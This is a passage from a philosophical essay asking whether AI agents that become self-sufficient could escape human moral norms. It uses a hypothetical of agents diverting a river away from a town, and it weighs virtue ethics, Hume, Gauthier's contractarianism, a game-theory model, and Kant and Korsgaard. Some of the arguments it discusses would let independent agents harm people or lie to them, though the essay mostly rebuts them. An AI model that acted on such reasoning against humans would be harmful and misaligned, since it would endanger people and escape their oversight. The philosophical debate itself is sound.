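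Philosophers of technology similarly ask whether machines have a good of their own, so that things can go well or badly for them regardless of what anyone wants from them. In *The Good of Non-Sentient Entities* (2013), John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that if organisms without feeling have such a good because selection gave their parts functions, then artefacts have one too, since designers select parts for what they do. Basl thinks this comparison shows that such a good matters little morally. In *Will Intelligent Machines Become Moral Patients?*, Parisa Moosavi assumes that ordinary artefacts have no good of their own. She argues that a machine's ability to improve on its original design through learning is no reason to treat it differently from them, though she allows that a machine could in principle be a moral patient.

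If AI systems reproduced and underwent selection without designers, little would change for Basl and Sandler, who already put artefacts and mindless organisms on the same level. Moosavi's comparison of AI systems with ordinary artefacts would become harder to sustain, because thermostats don't descend from thousands of earlier thermostats that outcompeted their rivals.

This suggests a way to solve the timing problem, which is to explain why ethics should *stop* applying to agents that were never human. On this account, while humans made and supplied the agents, the only standard for them was a secondary one, which came from human purposes and included sparing towns. Once the agents reproduced by themselves, they became a life form with a standard of its own. Thompson remarks that a tree can be badly deformed as a Japanese black pine, by the standard of its life form, and still win a prize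 as a bonsai, by a standard that comes from human purposes.

A secondary standard, however, doesn't impose duties. A faulty thermostat works badly but does not wrong its owner. If the agents were only artefacts before they became independent, then no moral norm bound them, so none could lapse. If they could already think and act for reasons, then by Thompson's own account they already had a life form, because he holds that an individual can think and act intentionally only if its life form allows for it. That life form was never the human one, so human standards did not bind them even when they were first switched on. In *The "Life" of the Mind*, Harris asks whether there could be persons that are not alive in the usual sense. Anyone who answers yes avoids this dilemma, but only by giving up the part of Thompson's theory that ties thought to life.

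A defender could instead compare the agents with dogs. Living with people is part of how dogs live, and a dog that savages its owner is defective as a dog. If keeping commitments to human suppliers was once part of how the agents lived, a population that separated from humans could gradually lose that feature, as feral dogs might over many generations. Thompson allows that what is characteristic of a kind can change over time. This makes a slow lapse of the norms somewhat plausible, but it doesn't support the claim that they lapse because the agents recently learned to make their own lubricant.

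### The wolf that can ask why

The philosopher John McDowell raised a well-known difficulty in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Until then it hunted with the pack because that comes naturally to wolves. Now it can consider alternatives, such as idling through the hunt and still taking a share of the meat, and it can ask why it should do what wolves do. The fact that wolves need to hunt together may not satisfy it, since the pack will manage with one idler. McDowell concludes that facts about a species can't justify virtue from outside to someone who has begun to ask such questions.

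The difficulty affects anyone who wants to excuse the agents by pointing to their way of living. If an agent can think about what to do, it can learn that river agents divert rivers and still ask why it should divert one. It might consider the town and decide to leave the water alone. Even if every other agent disagreed, the kind's usual behavior wouldn't show that this one had reasoned badly.

Thompson replies that McDowell misreads Foot, who isn't trying to give ethics a foundation that would convince someone with no grasp of it. On Thompson's account, justice is a reason for human beings partly because they take it to be one. He holds that confidence in such reasons must, at a certain level, be "groundless", and he thinks Foot and McDowell agree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reply, credited to the philosopher Micah Lott, that nature is normative for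 human reasoning but not directly for action. The wolf's nature helps determine what counts as thinking well about whether to hunt, without directly requiring it to hunt.

These replies answer the charge that Foot derives ethics from zoology, but they make her theory harder to apply to AI. If the members of a kind can recognise good practical reasoning only from within, outsiders can't use the theory to certify that kind's conduct as sound. The theory is harder still to apply to AI systems that learned to reason from human writing, because what such a system knows from within may be partly human. Thompson supposes that confining chimpanzees in zoos and teaching them sign language forcibly deforms chimpanzee life, which suggests he might call an agent's scruples about the town a deformation too. But unlike chimpanzees, the agents had no earlier way of living for training to deform.

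### Predators

If norms come from a kind's way of living, a wolf that refused to kill would be defective. But if a kind of AI agent lived by destroying towns, the theory would apparently have to call an agent of that kind good for doing it well. Many people would take that as a refutation of the theory.

Part of the worry comes from hearing "good" as praise. Foot follows the philosopher Peter Geach, who observed that we can understand what it is for a thing to be red without knowing what the thing is, but whether something is a good F depends on what F stands for. "A good wolf" means one that is well equipped to live as wolves do. It doesn't mean that wolves are good for elk, or that the world is better for having them.

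Foot also has an answer that applies only to kinds whose members act for reasons. Humans have killed outsiders throughout recorded history, but she doesn't conclude that doing so is a human virtue. Members of a rational kind can criticize what their kind regularly does, and may come to see that they have been reasoning badly. The agents' habit of draining towns could likewise rest on bad reasoning, as piracy does among humans.

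That answer isn't available in every case. Thompson accepts that there could be intelligent creatures in whose lives justice has no place, and he would have to say that nothing is wrong with their will when they take what they want. People who find this unacceptable will have to reject the restriction to kinds. But Thompson can still say that such creatures are extremely dangerous and that their victims suffer a terrible harm, so his position is less shocking than it first sounds.

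### "Human" or "rational animal"

One way to avoid immoralism about the Martians is to choose a wider kind. If the standard came from the kind "rational animal", Martians and perhaps AI agents would fall under the same norms as people. This would bring the theory closer to Kant, for whom morality binds every rational being. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a standard that comes from rationality alone may amount only to the advice to reason correctly, and Foot brought in human needs to say what reasoning correctly involves.

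Thompson objects on more technical grounds. He doubts that a judgment of the form "the S does F" can ever really be about a group wider than a single life form. He takes a botany book's statement that flowering plants photosynthesise to be a generalisation over many separate life forms, and the exceptions listed in the book are species such as dodder, not individual plants such as a sickly albino marigold. If he is right, "the rational animal keeps its promises" is shorthand for a claim about each rational kind, and someone would have to check it for each kind separately.

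The narrow choice also has odd results. If a twin human pushed a child into a canal, Thompson could not condemn the act by the human standard. He could still say that the standard for twin humans has exactly the same content, and condemn the act by that. The standard for AI agents might not match the human one. MacIntyre's title suggests something in between, since it names a kind of creature that is both rational and dependent, and he compares humans with dolphins at length. The agents would partly qualify because they depend on the river and on one another's honesty. But they could depend on one another completely without depending on the town.

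### Good of its kind and permitted to harm us

Even if the agents do live by diverting rivers, and an agent that does it well is a sound member of its kind with a sound will, it would not follow that the agents may take the town's water.

A judgment of defect, such as "This wolf is defective," concerns one party and, tacitly, its life form. Thompson (2004), in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, argues that justice has a different structure because it always links two parties. In an example he borrows from Leibniz, if Paris loves Helen, then by that very fact Helen is loved. Likewise, if the agents wrong the town, the town has thereby been wronged. Judging an agent defective or sound does not settle whether it has wronged anyone.

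Thompson thinks two parties can stand in this relation only if they fall under some common order, and he finds it difficult to say what supplies that order. He argues that accounts based on shared social practices fail to cover duties to outsiders. If a shared life form supplies the order, then the agents and the townspeople fall outside each other's justice, and neither can wrong the other. The claim about AI would then be correct if read as saying that it is not true that the agents wronged the town.

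Even then the agents would gain no right to the river. If they had one, the townspeople would owe it to them not to interfere, and that duty would require the same common order. So the townspeople may blow up the dam, though human standards of courage and good sense still apply to how they do it. Human standards also apply to the engineers who built the first agents and left them running.

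## The case that obligations need mutual dependence

Thompson found it hard to say what common order two parties need before one can wrong the other. Contractarians answer that moral norms are terms of cooperation that benefit each party. Neighbours do better under a rule against robbery, so each has a reason to keep it, and beings that gain nothing from the rule fall outside it. Contractarianism can also explain why buying a lubricant should matter. As long as the agents at the river bought it from humans, they had something to lose by ruining a human town.

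### Hume's circumstances of justice

Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argues that justice exists only because it is useful, and that making it useless would "suspend its obligation upon mankind". He mostly means the rules of property and promising, and he tests his view by imagining conditions where they would have no use. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother to call anything "mine". If people cared as much about their neighbours as about themselves, they would not need boundary stones or contracts. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck seize whatever will save them, whoever owned it, and a virtuous man who falls among ruffians arms himself with any sword he can reach. Justice binds people between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work can produce more, and where people favour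 themselves but can see the advantage of dealing fairly.

Hume uses water as an example. Where it is abundant, nobody owns it, and using a lot of it is not unjust. But he says that where water is scarce and land is plentiful, a country may treat water as property and not land. The river cannot supply both the town and the new plant, so it meets Hume's condition of scarcity.

Hume also imagines self-sufficient human beings, who could each survive and reproduce alone and had no contact with one another. He says that such a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. He then supposes that several families form one society, "totally disjoined from all others". The rules that keep the peace, he says, would apply throughout that society but "lose their force when carried one step farther".

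Here Hume comes very close to premise (1), that moral norms have force only among beings that share an ecological system. But he goes on to say that when separate societies deal with one another for mutual advantage, the boundaries of justice grow to include them. The boundary depends on whether rules between the parties would be useful, which they can be even when both societies are self-sufficient. The agents at the river can supply all their own needs, but they are not disjoined from the town, because they have taken its water. Hume's remark about disjoined societies would apply better to AI systems that had left for another planet.

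### Creatures that cannot make their resentment felt

Hume describes a case closer to the river in a different passage. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never make humans feel their resentment. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice. The creatures would have no right to property and would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them. Hume says animals are plainly in this situation.

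If the agents are strong enough, the townspeople are Hume's weak creatures and have no claim of justice to the water. But Hume's test is whether the weaker side can make its resentment felt, and a town may be able to do that without selling anything. If the townspeople can blow up the dam, the agents have a reason to reach an agreement with them. So if the agents learned to make the lubricant themselves, their duties of justice to the town would end only if it had no other way to make its resentment felt.

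Dependence does not guarantee justice on Hume's view either. A slave owner may depend on slaves for every meal, but if they can never resist him, he owes them no duties of justice under Hume's test. The test is whether the parties have roughly equal power, and mutual need is only one way to produce that equality.

The gentle treatment that Hume says humans would owe is also less secure when AI agents are the stronger side, because Hume traces humaneness to a feeling that human beings share. Agents that had acquired something like it in training might spare the town out of pity, but neither pity nor justice would restrain agents that had not. A follower of Hume could still call their conduct inhumane, since people can use that word for someone who feels nothing.

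Hume writes that the great superiority of Europeans over native Americans "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans stood to them as humans stand to animals, and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that he thought Europeans had exaggerated the difference. His theory still implies that if the difference had been as great as they supposed, they would have owed native Americans only gentle treatment.

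The philosopher Brian Barry (1989), in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his book *Theories of Justice*, rejects this implication but thinks Hume's circumstances explain very well when moral constraints will actually restrain people. They account for what victors have done to the defeated, the near-extermination of native peoples in North America and Australia, and how humans have treated other animals. On Barry's reading, Hume's test might help predict what the agents will do to a powerless town, but it would not make their conduct just.

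### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier gives the most developed modern version of contractarianism in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to derive morality from rational choice without moral premises. Moore, a critic, explains that this is attractive because nobody is puzzled that self-interest moves people, so if moral rules further people's interests, it is easy to say why people should obey them.

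The difficulty is that moral rules often require people to give up a gain. Gauthier starts from situations in which everyone does worse because each pursues his own advantage directly. If every fishing crew takes all it can, for example, the stock collapses, and all the crews would have done better under a limit. He concludes that a rational person becomes a "constrained maximizer", who keeps to fair terms with others who will do the same, even when cheating would bring in more on a particular day. Such people gain because others are willing to work with them, as long as others can tell that they will keep to those terms.

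The social contract theorist John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they own, so a party with little to offer can expect little, and one with nothing to offer is left out of the bargain. Gauthier accepts that this excludes animals and some severely disabled people from a morality based on mutual benefit.

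He does limit what people may do to improve their position before they bargain. They may not make others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The diversion makes the town worse off, because the town would have had its water without the agents. But the agents can reply that they would have had the whole river without the town. So the rule, oddly, seems to let each side take what it can from the natural flow, although it would protect a reservoir that the townspeople had dug. The agents' reply is questionable, because there would have been no agents if there had never been any humans. In any case, the rule doesn't help the town much, since it binds only parties that hope to gain by cooperating.

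### A model of when cooperation pays

A simple game theory model with invented numbers can illustrate how independence weakens the agents' incentive to cooperate. Suppose the AI side and the humans play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side either cooperates or cheats in each round. The AI side gets T in a round if it cheats while the humans cooperate, R if both cooperate, and P if both cheat, where T is larger than R and R is larger than P. After each round, there is a probability d of another round. If the AI side ever cheats, the humans never cooperate again.

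An AI side that always cooperates can expect R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If it cheats, it gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperating pays at least as well as cheating when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5 and R = 3, the result depends on how well the AI side does after cooperation breaks down. The last two columns assume a 0.9 chance of another round.

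| P | Chance of another round needed | Total from cooperating | Total from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 32 |

When P reaches 3, the AI side does as well without humans as with them. Cooperation then pays only if another round is certain to follow every time, and even then it pays no better than cheating. (Strictly speaking, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.)

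The model helps answer the objection that a small change in supplies could hardly matter morally. If the chance of another round is 0.9, cheating becomes more advantageous than cooperating once P passes about 2.78. Each step towards independence reduces the advantage of cooperating, and one small step, such as learning to make a lubricant, can remove the remaining advantage.

Self-sufficiency does not by itself bring P up to R. A country that could grow all its own food may still do better by importing some of it. Even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade by leaving others the work in which its own advantage is smallest. Agents that could survive without humans might therefore still lose a good deal by falling out with them. But these gains favour cooperation only if they outweigh what the agents could get by taking people's land and water. Horses could still pull a plough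 after tractors arrived, but most farmers stopped keeping them once a tractor made better use of the money and land.

P also includes any damage the humans do in retaliation after cooperation ends. If sabotage brought P down to 0, the required chance of another round would fall to 0.4, even if the humans had never sold the agents anything.

All this concerns when agents benefit from complying. Unless contractarianism is true, that is different from when they have an obligation to comply. Suppose a tenant is emigrating tomorrow and will never deal with her landlord again. He would gain by keeping her deposit, but most people think he still owes it to her.

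### Promises made before independence

Gauthier could agree that the landlord owes the deposit, because his constrained maximizers keep fair agreements even when they expect no further dealings. So the agents' obligations might outlast their dependence on humans. Suppose the agents promised never to dry out the town in exchange for lubricant they needed from humans. On Gauthier's theory, that promise would still bind them after they learned to make the lubricant themselves.

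The usual objection is that acquiring a disposition can benefit someone even when acting on it does not. A shopkeeper might gain by becoming so vengeful that thieves are afraid to rob him. If someone robs him anyway, it is still foolish to burn down the thief's street when his own shop is on it. Likewise, the agents may have gained by becoming reliable, but if they are purely self-interested, they seem to have no reason to stay reliable once they have everything they wanted from the bargain. Gauthier answers that if it was rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. His view of the agents' promise depends on that answer, which many philosophers reject.

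If the agents never made such a promise, Gauthier would ask what terms rational bargainers would have agreed to. The answer depends on when the imagined bargain takes place. Before the agents became independent, humans could have demanded protection for the town, but afterwards they might have nothing to offer in return. A self-interested agent would prefer the later date, and it is hard to see why self-interest would require the earlier one.

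### Ethics as what keeps a society going

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) starts from societies rather than bargainers. She thinks systems of ethics evolved along with the human species and its societies. She has since described the core of ethics as a negotiated or discovered equilibrium that creates and sustains a society.

An equilibrium of this kind does not require agreement. Bryson gives the example of yeast, in which some cells release enzymes that take energy to make and that digest food outside the cell, feeding their neighbours, while other cells only eat. When the producers become rare, the free riders starve and the producers spread, but when the free riders become rare, surplus food builds up and they spread again. The mixture uses the available food more efficiently than either strain could alone. Bryson suggests that human societies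 may similarly praise people for providing public goods because self-interest already ensures that many others will provide too little.

If ethics is whatever sustains a society, a society of AI systems could have an ethics of its own. Bryson weighs what two potential societies, "our own and the robots'", would gain or lose from giving AI moral status. She predicts that any self-learning machine would soon evolve preferences that suit its own nature. It might end up no more like humans than crabgrass is. But she does not infer that human norms would stop applying to it. She concludes that people should not build AI to which they would owe anything, and that those who make machines should be responsible for them, as owners are for a dog that kills a child.

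Her definition of moral action even counts against the claim. She says an agent acts morally or immorally when it has a choice, a society considers one option more beneficial, and the agent can recognise this and act on it. The society need not be the agent's own, since a pet can behave well or badly by human rules. If the agents at the river know what the townspeople think of the diversion and could have built the plant elsewhere, they meet the definition without belonging to human society.

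Even if the agents' own ethics permitted the diversion, that would not excuse them either. Bryson accepts that the Nazis had an elaborate ethics in her sense, and says that comparing societies requires a stated measure, such as how equal they are. The agents' society would do badly on a measure that counted deaths from thirst.

### Persons of a different nature

Even if the agents count as persons, they may have so little in common with people that mutual respect is hard to sustain. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome*, Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016) argue that AI persons might have such a different nature from humans that the two groups could not live peacefully in one territory. It seems natural to think that humans and persons from another planet would have prudential and ethical reasons to respect one another, but they question whether we can safely assume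 the same of humans and AI persons.

In Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, the moneylender Shylock defends himself by listing what Jews share with Christians. They eat the same food, catch the same diseases and bleed when pricked. Most of that list would not apply to the agents at the river. But Shylock ends by asking whether people who are wronged will not take revenge, and the agents could do that, unlike Hume's weak creatures. So prudential reasons for respect can survive without a shared nature, as long as each side can hurt the other.

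If coexistence proved impossible, Hume would probably compare the situation to war, in which he says justice between the warring parties is suspended and the laws of war take its place. Lawrence and colleagues treat human persons, persons from other planets and AI persons as having the same "ultimate moral significance" despite their different natures, so two groups that could not live together might both still matter morally.

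### Moral standing that comes from relations

Anyone who thinks humans would owe nothing to independent agents needs a theory that ties moral standing to relations. The philosophers Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) offer one in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think people first meet an animal or a machine in some relation to themselves and decide how to respond to it, and only afterwards credit it with properties that justify the response. They think the usual method gets this order wrong by starting from a property, such as sentience, and concluding that any entity with it has moral standing. On their view, an AI system's standing therefore depends on its role in social life. If the agents acquired their standing by working with people, it might seem to end when they stop working with people.

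Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not say what happens when a relation ends, and their theory does not imply that obligations end with it. Separation ends only some relations. The agents no longer buy from people, but they are still upstream neighbours, and perhaps enemies. Gunkel also draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another being makes an ethical demand on us in the encounter itself, before we know what it is. If a stranger can make that demand before we have any dealings with them, it is unclear why the end of dealings should cancel it. Coeckelbergh thinks that people partly create moral standing by declaring it, and that it then has some stability as a social fact. Similarly, a citizen who emigrates and loses contact with their country usually remains a citizen until someone formally ends their citizenship. On his account, humans might be able to withdraw the agents'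 standing, but the agents would not lose it merely by making their own spare parts.

The theory has more difficulty explaining what the agents owe the town. They might come to see people as an obstacle and then find nothing in them to respect. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh criticise humans for doing something similar to farm animals by treating them as raw material. Critics, including the philosopher Vincent Müller, say that without fixed criteria, moral judgments will become inconsistent across contexts. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that relativism doesn't have to mean having no standards, because people can set standards together and keep renewing them, but this reply is less helpful when the agents and the town have stopped talking.

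Another critic, Henrik Skaug Sætra, objects that how we relate to others depends on their properties, so the theory relies on properties after all. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept that properties play a role, as they appear to us within a relation. This may be enough to protect the townspeople, because the agents predicted that the town would lose its water and so already knew what the people there needed.

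### Wild animals and isolated peoples

Most wild animals live without human help, and few of them could harm the people who harm them. Nearly everyone thinks a man who sets fire to a fox for fun does wrong, although he has nothing to gain or fear from the fox. Barry argues that theories that treat morality as a practice of mutually advantageous restraint cannot imply direct duties not to make animals suffer, and he counts this against them. He says that once we admit that bears suffer from bear-baiting, we have a basis for condemning it.

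Barry sees no reason in principle why Rawls's method could not cover animals. Negotiators aboard Noah's Ark who did not know their own species could choose rules for humans and animals. But he doubts that it helps to ask what we would want if we were bears, because we already know that bears suffer and the question adds puzzles about identity.

Humans are more powerful than foxes and bears and can do without them, just as the agents at the river are more powerful than the town and can do without it. So anyone who thinks humans have direct duties to foxes cannot say that the agents owe the town nothing *because* they don't need it.

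In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose a political theory of animal rights in which some duties depend on how a group of animals is related to humans. They hold that all sentient animals have certain basic rights, such as not to be killed or confined for human purposes. Beyond these rights, domesticated animals should be fellow citizens, while wild animals should have something like the sovereignty of independent nations. Humans should mostly leave wild animals to live their own lives, should not colonise or destroy their habitats, and should limit the harm that roads and pollution do to these animals.

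On this theory, separation changes what humans owe animals. Humans have fewer duties to care for wild animals than for pets, but a stronger duty to keep out of their territory. Donaldson and Kymlicka's reasoning about animals would also treat the town and the agents as two sovereign communities. The agents could then refuse to help the town with its roads or schools, but taking its river would look like aggression.

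Isolated peoples provide a test case in which both sides are human. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, do not trade with the outside world and have long driven visitors away. Indian law forbids outsiders to approach. If justice required mutual dependence, a mining company that could take the island without risk would do the islanders no injustice by taking it, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

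In 2018 the islanders killed an American missionary who had landed illegally. Many people excuse them because visitors can bring diseases to which isolated peoples have little immunity, and because the islanders could not know what he wanted. But people who excuse a killing usually assume that some norm against killing applied, and there would have been nothing to excuse if isolation had put the islanders beyond every norm.

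Neither case matches the river exactly. The islanders are human, so a theory that limits norms to humans can explain why norms cover them. Foxes are not human, but they are also not morally responsible for what they do. No known population is both non-human and a community of moral agents.

### How contractarians can reply

A follower of Hume can say that burning the fox is cruel without being unjust. People feel for animals, and the laws of humanity rest on that feeling. This view accounts for most of what people think about foxes, but it leaves the weak dependent on the feelings of the strong. The philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined visitors from space with no concern for human life. AI agents that also lacked such feelings might have no reason to be gentle.

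Contractarians can also appeal to third parties. The islanders have nothing to trade, but other people care about them, and a government that seized their island would face protests and perhaps sanctions. The town might likewise have allies whose cooperation the agents still want. Barry considers a similar argument for protecting animals, based on human sympathy. He objects that people sympathise mainly with pets and animals like them, and that most animal suffering is a by-product of making money or doing research, so protecting human interests would protect animals very little. The town's allies might be just as selective, and an AI population strong enough to ignore all humans could ignore the allies too.

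Gauthier can instead accept the conclusion that a party with nothing to offer has no claims. He could say that people's feelings about islanders and foxes come from habits formed among rough equals who expected to meet again. This reply is consistent. If moral theory has to begin by giving a self-interested agent a reason to be moral, judgments about islanders carry little weight against his view. But many people are more confident that taking the island would be wrong than they are in any theory of rational choice, and they will treat the case as a refutation.

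### Two ecologies on one planet

AI systems depend on humans today. If some later became self-sufficient on Earth, they would still compete with people for land and energy. A solar field can cover ground that might have grown food, and nearly all the energy machines use becomes heat, which has to go into a river or the air before it escapes into space.

Competition over resources gives each side a reason to accept limits, even if they never trade. India and Pakistan divided the rivers of the Indus basin by treaty in 1960, and the treaty survived several wars before India suspended it in 2025. Each country could hurt the other, and both wanted a predictable water supply.

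Competition also increases what the stronger side can gain by cheating. If taking the whole river raises T from 5 to 9 in the model, while R stays at 3 and P at 1, the minimum chance of another round that makes cooperation worthwhile rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Better access to the dam would reduce that minimum by lowering P. For a contractarian, the town's claim to its water may depend more on whether the townspeople can still reach the dam than on whether the agents still buy anything from the town.

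## The case that moral norms hold for every rational agent or every being that can be harmed

Many philosophers think the town has a claim to its water whether or not anyone can reach the dam. Some hold that moral norms apply to any being that can reason about what to do, including the agents at the river. Others hold that the townspeople's thirst is a reason against diverting the water, no matter who ordered the diversion. Both groups reject premise (1), that moral norms have force only among beings that share an ecological system.

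### Kant on lying

Kant says in the preface to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings, not only humans. He adds that the obligation is based on neither human nature nor "the circumstances of the world" in which a human being lives, which rules out ecology as well as biology as its basis. Learning to make a lubricant changes the agents' circumstances, but on Kant's view no such change can release a rational being from the moral law.

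Kant starts from the premise, which he thinks everyone accepts, that a moral law holds with absolute necessity. Experience can teach people only what tends to be true of the creatures they have met, for example that lying damages trust among people who need one another. A rule based on experience might fail for other creatures, so Kant calls it a practical rule, not a moral law. He concludes that if there are moral laws at all, they must come from the idea of a rational being in general, and they bind humans because humans are rational. One can accept this inference but reject its premise, as Flanagan and colleagues do when they say that moral imperatives are ultimately hypothetical.

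Kant says that everything in nature follows laws, but only a rational being can act on its own idea of a law. His test is whether that being could will the principle it acts on as a law for everyone. Suppose the agents tell the townspeople that the river will return in spring, knowing it won't, so that nobody attacks the dam. The lie works only because the townspeople trust such assurances. If everyone lied whenever it was useful, that trust would disappear, so the agents could not will their principle as a law for everyone and still expect the lie to work. The argument requires only beings that tell one another things, so it applies whether or not they need food, had a childhood or depend on suppliers.

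Kant's argument for helping others is harder to extend to the agents. He says nobody can will a world in which no one helps anyone, because they may one day need help themselves. Agents that were sure they would never need anything from others might be able to will it. But taking the river was more than a refusal to help. Kant also requires rational beings to treat one another as ends in themselves, and leaving people to die of thirst for the sake of a cooling plant hardly treats them as ends.

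Even if the moral law is the same for every rational being, particular duties can differ. Kant accepts that applying morality to humans requires knowledge of humans. A rule against driving when tired would not concern agents that never tire, though a rule against carelessly endangering others would. Kant also thinks the word "ought" does not apply to a perfectly good will, which does what is right by its own nature. He would say that moral commands do not apply to an AI system only if it had such a will, which is the opposite of the case at the river.

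### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to show how obligation arises in any mind that can reflect on its own desires. Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures of 1992, argues roughly as follows:

(1) A reflective being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.

(2) While it reflects, it cannot act until it accepts something as a reason.

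(3) What it accepts depends on how it thinks of itself, which Korsgaard calls its practical identity.

(4) It needs some practical identity because it is reflective, whichever identity it happens to have.

(5) So if it values anything, it must value its own reflective nature, which Korsgaard calls its humanity.

(6) Other reflective beings can make their reasons count for it, because reasons are not private.

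(7) So it must respect their humanity too.

Steps (1) to (3) leave room for a good deal of relativism. People think of themselves as parents, citizens, believers or psychiatrists, and each identity rules out some actions. Someone who thinks of herself as a psychiatrist, for example, will not repeat what a patient tells her. An AI agent that thought of itself above all as a river agent might find that its identity ruled out cheating other river agents but put no limits on how it treated towns. Korsgaard accepts that her argument has not yet produced any duty to everyone. It shows that a reflective being must act on principles it can will as laws, but not that these laws must take every rational being into account.

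Steps (4) and (5) are supposed to close this gap. Korsgaard imagines someone who says that people's deepest ties are to their own communities. If he defends this by saying that human beings *need* such ties, he appeals to something true of everyone and treats human needs as a source of reasons. A river agent that defended its loyalty by saying that reflective beings need something to be loyal to would likewise be treating the needs of all reflective beings as a source of reasons.

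It is not obvious that we must value whatever makes our valuing possible. Nobody could value anything without oxygen, but people value oxygen only because it keeps them alive. In her later essay *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard puts the step differently, arguing that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing, we express the value we place on ourselves. This is more convincing, but it applies only to beings that think of their ends this way. The agents might want cooling water without thinking that their getting it is good absolutely.

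Korsgaard admits that consistency alone does not get her to step (7). I can accept that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me, and still not care about yours. She therefore turns to Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could understand. She thinks reasons are public in the same way as meanings. People find it nearly impossible to hear words in a language they know as mere noise, and if someone calls your name and you keep walking, you are ignoring them. If a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him, he will realise that he would resent it and would think his tormentor ought to stop, and he has then admitted that he ought to stop tormenting you.

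On this account, a shared language matters more than a shared supply chain. The agents at the river understand English, so the townspeople can ask how the agents would like it if someone cut off their power. Even if the agents' descendants lost every human language, the townspeople might still obligate them, since Korsgaard thinks that animals obligate us through their cries. But her argument relies on the listener being able to resent being treated the same way. An agent that would only record a loss of power and look for another source could answer the townspeople's question truthfully without acknowledging any obligation to them.

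Korsgaard also considers alien scientists. Because they do science, she says, they have already asked what they ought to believe, so they must share general concepts such as "right" and "good", though perhaps not more specific ones such as "cowardly". The same would be true of agents that do research to design their own chips, if they really ask what they ought to believe. She thinks such beings might solve their moral problems differently from humans, because their problems may differ.

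### Agents and "shmagents"

Korsgaard's theory is a form of constitutivism, the view that the norms of rationality and morality follow from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch objected in 2006 that such a theory can't explain why the norms bind anyone. The rules of chess determine how a knight moves, but they give nobody a reason to play chess. Similarly, a being might not care whether it counts as an agent. It might be content to be what Enoch calls a "shmagent", something very like an agent that lacks whatever aim makes a being an agent. The machines at the river could say that they are happy to be shmagents and to keep performing "shmactions", such as diverting the river.

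Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that anyone who considers whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Chess is different, because a player can leave the board and consider whether the game is worth playing. Even a person deciding whether to end his life is acting as an agent while he decides. So a shmagent that asks for a reason to be an agent is already an agent, and a being that never asks for reasons has raised no challenge.

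Ferrero grants that some things can be wholly indifferent to agency. Under constitutivism, whether the machines at the river have duties depends on whether they weigh reasons, wherever their lubricant comes from. If they adjust the flow without weighing any reasons, they have no duties. If they debate whether the diversion is fair to the town, they are agents and cannot escape agency's norms by declaring that they don't care about them.

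Other constitutivist replies put less weight on whether anyone can escape agency. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that agents can have authoritative reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. Similarly, a couple may have had no particular reason to become parents but still have good reason to feed their baby. Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks philosophers on both sides have overestimated the objection because they misunderstand where agency's norm gets its authority.

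The more serious problem for constitutivists is deriving any particular moral norm from agency. Ferrero sets this task aside and notes that some critics think the nature of agency is too thin a basis for it. Agency might require choosing effective means and keeping plans consistent, but the agents could do both while draining the river. To show that agency itself forbids the diversion, a constitutivist needs something like Korsgaard's steps (5) to (7), which are the steps most open to doubt.

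### Moral facts and evolved minds

A moral realist can avoid this problem by saying that nobody may kill a town's people by draining the river for cooling water, and that this is simply a fact that does not come from the nature of agency. Realism alone does not guarantee a norm that covers everyone, as Railton's example of oxygen and bacteria showed, but most realists believe in norms of this kind. Korsgaard objects that people believe in such facts only because they are already confident that morality's claims are justified, so the facts can't justify that confidence.

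Sharon Street raises a different difficulty in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the fact that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, nearly everyone thinks they have strong reasons to look after their own children, and ancestors who were inclined to do so left more descendants. Creatures that evolved like Darwin's hive-bees would value different things. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in, and argues that either possible answer creates problems for their view.

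A realist may say that natural selection's influence on people's moral beliefs has no relation to the moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. People's moral beliefs could then be true only by an extraordinary coincidence. Careful reflection would not help much, because people reflect by testing some moral beliefs against others, and selection influenced all of them.

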